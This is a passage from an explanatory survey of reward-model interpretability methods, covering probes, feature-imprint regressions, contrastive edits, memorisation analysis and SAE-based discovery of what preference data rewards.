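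But the ratings could also produce the correlations between the heads' outputs, even if the ratings themselves are less correlated. Suppose the helpfulness and correctness ratings each consist of a shared part and an independent part of equal variance. The ratings would then have a correlation of 0.5. If the hidden state encoded only the shared part, both heads would learn to predict it, and their outputs would have a correlation of 1.

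The heads' scores may also agree because the qualities they measure occur together in the responses. A longer answer in HH may also be more detailed, complex and helpful, so accurate detectors for these qualities would agree even if they used separate features. The analysis also pooled responses to 800 prompts. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of reward for each prompt, so differences in that level could make the heads' scores rise and fall together without affecting which response is preferred.

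The heads don't all measure the same thing. The same researcher used HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate ratings for five qualities, to find pairs of responses that differed mainly in one quality. The verbosity head scored the more verbose response higher in 95% of 200 such pairs. In 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head scored the more helpful response higher only 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the heads labeled as safety and instruction following. A shared evaluation might produce this result, but the gap is small for a sample of that size, and the safety label may be wrong.

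Because Wang and colleagues froze the backbone, the original scalar head still works on ArmoRM's hidden states. Researchers could calculate the original reward for each response, subtract the part of each head's output that this reward predicts, and measure the correlations again. They should use the difference in scores between the two responses in each preference pair, which removes the effect of the prompt, and choose responses of similar length. If most of the correlations disappeared, the heads would mainly have the original reward in common. If they remained, the more likely cause would be the ratings or features that tend to occur together.

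The analysis also reports that probes could predict whether each head's output was above its median, with accuracies of 74% to 92%. It treats this as evidence that the model has learned something real for each label, but a suitable linear probe could score 100% even for a head with random weights, because every output is a linear function of the hidden state. The reported accuracies were lower because the researcher had compressed the hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 50.

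### Using what the score leaves out

ArmoRM needed human and GPT-4 ratings to get more information from its hidden states. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses a reward model's hidden states without any new labels. In the kind of reinforcement learning it studies, a language model writes eight responses to a prompt and is trained towards those with above-average rewards. The paper's method first adjusts the rewards so that responses with similar hidden states in the reward model get more similar rewards.

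The adjustment uses a similarity K for each pair of responses, which is near 1 if their hidden states are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. With only two responses, the adjustment leaves the average reward unchanged and divides the difference between the rewards by 1 + 2λK, where λ sets the amount of smoothing. For example, if K is 0.5 and λ is 1, rewards of 3 and 1 become 2.5 and 1.5.

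With a second-generation Skywork reward model, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, from 35.9% to 44.2%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate rose only from 35.5% to 36.0%.

Li and colleagues also tried other measures of similarity on the Qwen model. Using differences in reward instead of hidden states gave almost no benefit. Hidden states from the language model that wrote the responses gave a moderate benefit, and assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong responses made the results worse than no adjustment. So the reward model's hidden states contain useful information that its scores don't, and an ordinary language model's hidden states contain only part of that information.

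The distance between two hidden states nevertheless had a correlation of 0.873 with the difference in reward. Despite this correlation, the hidden states may not vary mostly along w. Puri and Prakash, apparently measuring the same reward model, found that most of the squared distance between sound and harmful answers was at right angles to w. The correlation may arise because responses that differ more in quality also differ more in content. Li and colleagues did not separate the component along w from the component at right angles to it, so their results don't show whether the extra information describes the responses or evaluates them.

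Researchers have also used probes to look for evaluations in language models that have no scalar head. Marks and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) followed up their pilot on film reviews by training probes to estimate feedback from the activations of fine-tuned language models, then compared the estimates with the actual feedback. They called the activation patterns that a model acquires from feedback "learned feedback patterns". A probe could predict feedback accurately because the language model has learned an evaluation, or because the probe itself combines ordinary features, such as emotional words, into one.

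### Designing a probe study of separateness

To test whether Skywork detects false medical claims separately from scoring them, researchers would need pairs of responses that differ in one claim but match in length and style. Some prompts should request a false claim, such as a wrong answer for a quiz, so that false claims do not always deserve low scores. Otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting the reward rather than whether the claim is false.

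They would then remove each hidden state's component along w and train a new probe on what was left. If that probe still worked on new prompts, and did better than one trained on random labels for each prompt, the last layer would contain information about false claims separate from the reward. This result would rule out complete collapse, but it could occur under any of the three accounts.

To distinguish between the accounts, the researchers would have to remove the probed directions at successive layers, as in the ablation test for an evaluative variable. If removal still changed the reward at the last layer, the directions might contain part of such a variable. To check this, the researchers would need to test whether removal also changed the scores of responses that had other faults but no false claims.

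Finally, they could apply the original probe, without retraining it, to the Llama model that Skywork was made from and see whether preference training had moved the feature.

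## What can be learned from inputs and scores alone?

Probes need a model's hidden states, but many researchers study reward models using only input text and output scores. They label each response for properties such as length, politeness or refusal, then use regression to estimate how much each property adds to the reward when the others stay the same. Some instead predict the model's accuracy, which is how often it ranks a preference pair as the annotator did. To check whether a property affects the score, researchers can change that property in a response and score it again.

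The results depend heavily on the choice of labels. Suppose a reward model gives accurate responses 2 points more than inaccurate ones and ignores length. Each preference pair contains one response of each kind, and the accurate one is also the longer one in 75% of pairs. The longer response will then score higher by an average of

0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point

A regression on length alone would attribute this point to length. If the researchers also labeled accuracy, the estimate for length would fall to zero.

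### Intended and unintended properties

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied this method to HH, the Anthropic data used to train the GPT-J reward model. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in all 160,800 pairs for 19 properties. Anthropic collected the data to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, so the researchers call these two properties target features. They call the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, spoiler features because a model might learn to reward them by accident.

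Their regression for the reward of a response is

r = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error

where each t is 1 if the response has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α is the same for both responses in a pair but differs between pairs, so a property that both responses share has no effect on the estimates. This suits a reward model, whose scores are only comparable within a prompt. The researchers call β the feature imprint of a property.

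They compared two OpenAssistant reward models with 435 million parameters each. The earlier model was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, whose rewards range from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH apparently led the later model to reward harmless text and rely less on eloquence.

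The later model still ranked 26% of the HH pairs in the opposite order to the annotators. The annotators may have been wrong about some of these. Where GPT-4's labels favoured one response, they matched the annotator's choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the annotators did, but in only 34% of those that both ranked the opposite way. GPT-4 and the reward models may also make the same mistakes. GPT-4's labels are coarse, too. They favoured neither response in 73% of pairs, so the imprints of helpfulness and harmlessness depend mostly on the remaining 27%.

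Revel and colleagues also tested the effect of style by having another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone. They analysed the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Sentiment was the only property they tracked that predicted which rankings became wrong. When rewriting made the chosen response less positive, the odds of such an error rose by 13%. This is a small effect, since an error rate of 10% would become about 11%. The rewriting also changed several properties at once, so they again needed a regression to separate them, and a change in wording that they didn't label could be the real cause.

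### Editing one property at a time

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, made more targeted edits. They had GPT-4o mark the words in a response that were relevant to one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity or verbosity, and then change the response along that attribute. Each edit either worsened the response the reward model preferred or improved the other one. The researchers then counted how often each kind of edit reversed the model's preference.

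They tested three small open models, two of which appear to be the ones in *SEAL*. One of the three was trained on the harmlessness part of HH. On pairs from that data, its preference was most affected by edits that made the preferred response more harmful, less neutral, less sensitive or more willing to answer. The researchers also ranked all 15 attributes by how often editing them reversed each model's preference. This model's ranking had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. The result fits the rise in the harmlessness imprint, and it comes from changing the text instead of from correlations in existing text.

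Edits can also reveal differences between models that prefer the same response. In one comparison, one response declined to give private information about a phone number and the other tried to find out about its owner. Both OpenAssistant models preferred the one that declined. For the model without harmlessness training, each of the five most damaging edits reversed this preference, including edits to the response's relevance and assertiveness. For the model with harmlessness training, only two of the top five did, those to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model with harmlessness training had a more trustworthy reason for its preference.

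One example is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the number of reversals also depends on the gap between the original rewards. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by 0.3 points reverses a lead of 0.2 points but not a lead of 3. Counting reversals therefore misses small effects. In about 61% of comparisons on HelpSteer2, where responses run to about 800 words, none of the 15 edits to the less preferred response reversed the preference. Measuring the change in reward would avoid this problem, and Jiang and colleagues do this for individual examples.

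In one of these examples, the user asks about betting on dog fights, and the preferred response avoids answering. Making this response disrespectful to the user, or adding false information to it, raised its reward. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also preferred some disrespectful edits.

Editing a response gives better evidence of what causes its score than a regression does, if the edit changes only what the researchers intended. Such edits are hard to make in ordinary prose. Making a response less helpful may also make it vaguer and shorter, and GPT-4o may make bigger changes when editing one attribute than another. Researchers can control for a side effect by comparing the edit with a second one that shares it. For example, they could compare removing a useful sentence with removing a useless one of the same length.

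### General rules and memorised pairs

A reward model can rank a pair correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorised the pair. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) distinguishes these cases using two datasets in which users chose between chatbot responses, PRISM (about 58,000 preference pairs) and Community Alignment (137,000). For each dataset, the researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 25 subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 of these subsets and was missing from the other five.

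For every pair, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the user's choice, and calculated

counterfactual memorisation = (average when the pair was in training) − (average when it was not)

If the averages are 0.95 and 0.55, the memorisation score is 0.40. A pair that the models would rank correctly anyway has a score near zero.

The researchers used language models and other classifiers to label 84 properties of each response, including complexity, emotion, politeness, compliance and sycophancy. They added information about the users and about which chatbot wrote each response. They then trained a small neural network to predict the averages and the memorisation score from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives R², the share of variation the network explained, on pairs it was not trained on.

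| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability, pair in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average probability, pair not in training | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Some of this explanatory power doesn't come from the text. One of the best predictors for training pairs was how strongly users preferred the chosen response. The reward models became very confident about easy pairs, where the preference was strong, but only if they had trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory because they think a model should memorise difficult pairs instead. But for PRISM, the training loss took the strength of the user's preference into account, so the loss may explain part of the effect.

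In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 chatbots wrote each response. The reward models never received this information, so they must have inferred it from each chatbot's style. They gave higher scores to the chatbots that users tended to prefer, and did badly on unseen pairs in which the user preferred a response from a less popular chatbot.

The reward models also relied on length and compliance. On unseen pairs, they tended to favour the longer or more complex response and the one that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the training pairs in which the user chose a refusal or a shorter answer. These memorised exceptions partly hide the length bias on the training pairs, so it is stronger on new text than those pairs suggest. Tests for such a bias should use pairs that the model has not trained on.

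Verhoeven and colleagues caution that these are associations, and say that establishing causes would require controlled edits to the model's internal representations. Such edits are necessary to find out how length raises the score, but editing the text would be enough to test whether it does.

Memorisation also makes it harder to tell whether preference training adds features. A model that ranks a pair correctly only after training on it has learned something that its general rules don't cover. It could store this as a new feature for very specific content or as slight changes to many existing weights, and its scores would be the same in both cases.

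### Finding properties without a list

Researchers can only label the properties they think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to find properties automatically in seven preference datasets. The researchers used a general-purpose OpenAI model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. For each dataset, they then trained an SAE on the differences between the two embeddings in each pair of responses. Each SAE had only 32 features, about four of which were active on a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature from examples, and the researchers kept only descriptions that correctly predicted where the feature was active.

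This use of SAEs differs from those in the earlier sections because the activations don't come from a reward model. A feature for jokes in the embeddings shows that the responses differ in humour and that the embedding model represents this difference. A reward model trained on the same data could represent humour differently or not at all.

To connect the features to preferences, Movva and colleagues predicted the annotator's choice from each feature in turn:

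P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature and ℓ is the difference in length between the responses. Including ℓ keeps a feature from appearing important just because it tends to occur in longer responses. Together, the features achieved about two-thirds of a 3-billion-parameter reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest presumably comes from details that 32 features can't capture. The embeddings are also unlikely to encode whether a response is correct, so the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics problems.

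Preferences often differed between datasets. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two would learn from conflicting preferences about refusals.

Some features need careful interpretation. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although most annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data might learn to penalise irrelevance, or it might penalise sustainability even when a user asks for eco-friendly travel. Scoring a few responses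 to such a request would show which it had learned.

Movva and colleagues ran a causal test on the LMArena data. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained new reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. Training on the original labels had evidently led the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Like the similar experiment in *SAFER*, this test shows what a reward model learns from the data but not how it represents what it learns.

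A feature that matters only for certain prompts can disappear in an average over the whole dataset. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) addressed this by grouping similar preference pairs before comparing chosen and rejected responses. They used an SAE trained on layer 24 of a Llama 3.1 8B language model, clustered related features, and analysed Dolci, an open preference dataset. Their method can distinguish a preference for refusing unsafe requests from a preference for refusing harmless requests for advice, which an overall count of refusals would combine.

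To check their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the language model on Dolci with DPO and measured how the features in its responses changed. When they grouped pairs by the content of the responses, the predictions matched the changes closely, with an R² of 0.9. When they grouped pairs by prompt, R² was 0.58, perhaps because many of these groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. They also predicted that Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe on standard tests. However, they tested a language model rather than a reward model. They also measured the features on prompts from Dolci, so the match might be weaker on other prompts.

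Researchers can also avoid a list of properties by scoring every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten reward models, including the Gemma model that favoured "Love" and the Llama model that favoured "Freedom". The lowest-ranked answers differed in ways that a list of sensible answers would have missed. They were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama model.

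The Llama model also ranked "homosexuals" second from the bottom. The researchers found a similar problem when they had the models score the names of more than 7,000 things and people that website visitors had ranked in pairwise votes. Visitors ranked "Black people" 203rd, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect such terms occur disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses, so the models learn to penalise the terms themselves. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and scores for such short answers may not carry over to full ones.

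Common words also tended to get higher rewards. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was still statistically significant in five of the ten models. They suggest it comes from the base models, which learn in pretraining to predict common words.

### When are scores enough?

Scores are enough to show what a reward model rewards. To test for a length bias, a developer could pad several hundred responses with sentences that add no content, then score both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the model rewards padding, however it computes its scores. The developer could then balance the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the training data and repeat the test to check whether this worked. The test needs no access to weights or activations, so it would also work on a closed model that a company made available for scoring.

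The same test can't show whether length affects the reward directly or through an evaluative variable, because two models that differ in this way, like Models A and B, can have matching scores on every text, edited or not.

Combining edits can give a hint of an evaluative variable. Suppose a false claim lowers a response's score by 2 points and an insult lowers it by 1, but the two together lower it by only 2.2. If the head weighted independent features for the two faults, the score would fall by 3, so something before the head must make them interact. It could be an evaluative variable that levels off for very bad responses, but it could also be the final normalisation step or an input feature that responds to both faults.

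A score that doesn't change is also ambiguous. If adding harmful advice to a response leaves its reward the same, the model may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and given it no weight. In the first case the model needs better features, perhaps from training on more examples, while in the second it may only need a different weighting. A probe is needed to tell the two cases apart.

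Internal evidence can also suggest properties to test. For example, Riggs and Brinkmann found the phrase "No problem!", which few people would have thought to label.

Finally, a developer who wants to correct a model without retraining it needs to know which feature to change. The low score for "homosexuals" could come from a feature for that word or from a broader feature for unsafe content that the word activates. Suppressing the broader feature would also raise the rewards of responses that really are unsafe. Scoring neutral sentences that contain the word would show how far the penalty extends, but the developer would have to look inside the model to find out whether a narrower feature exists.
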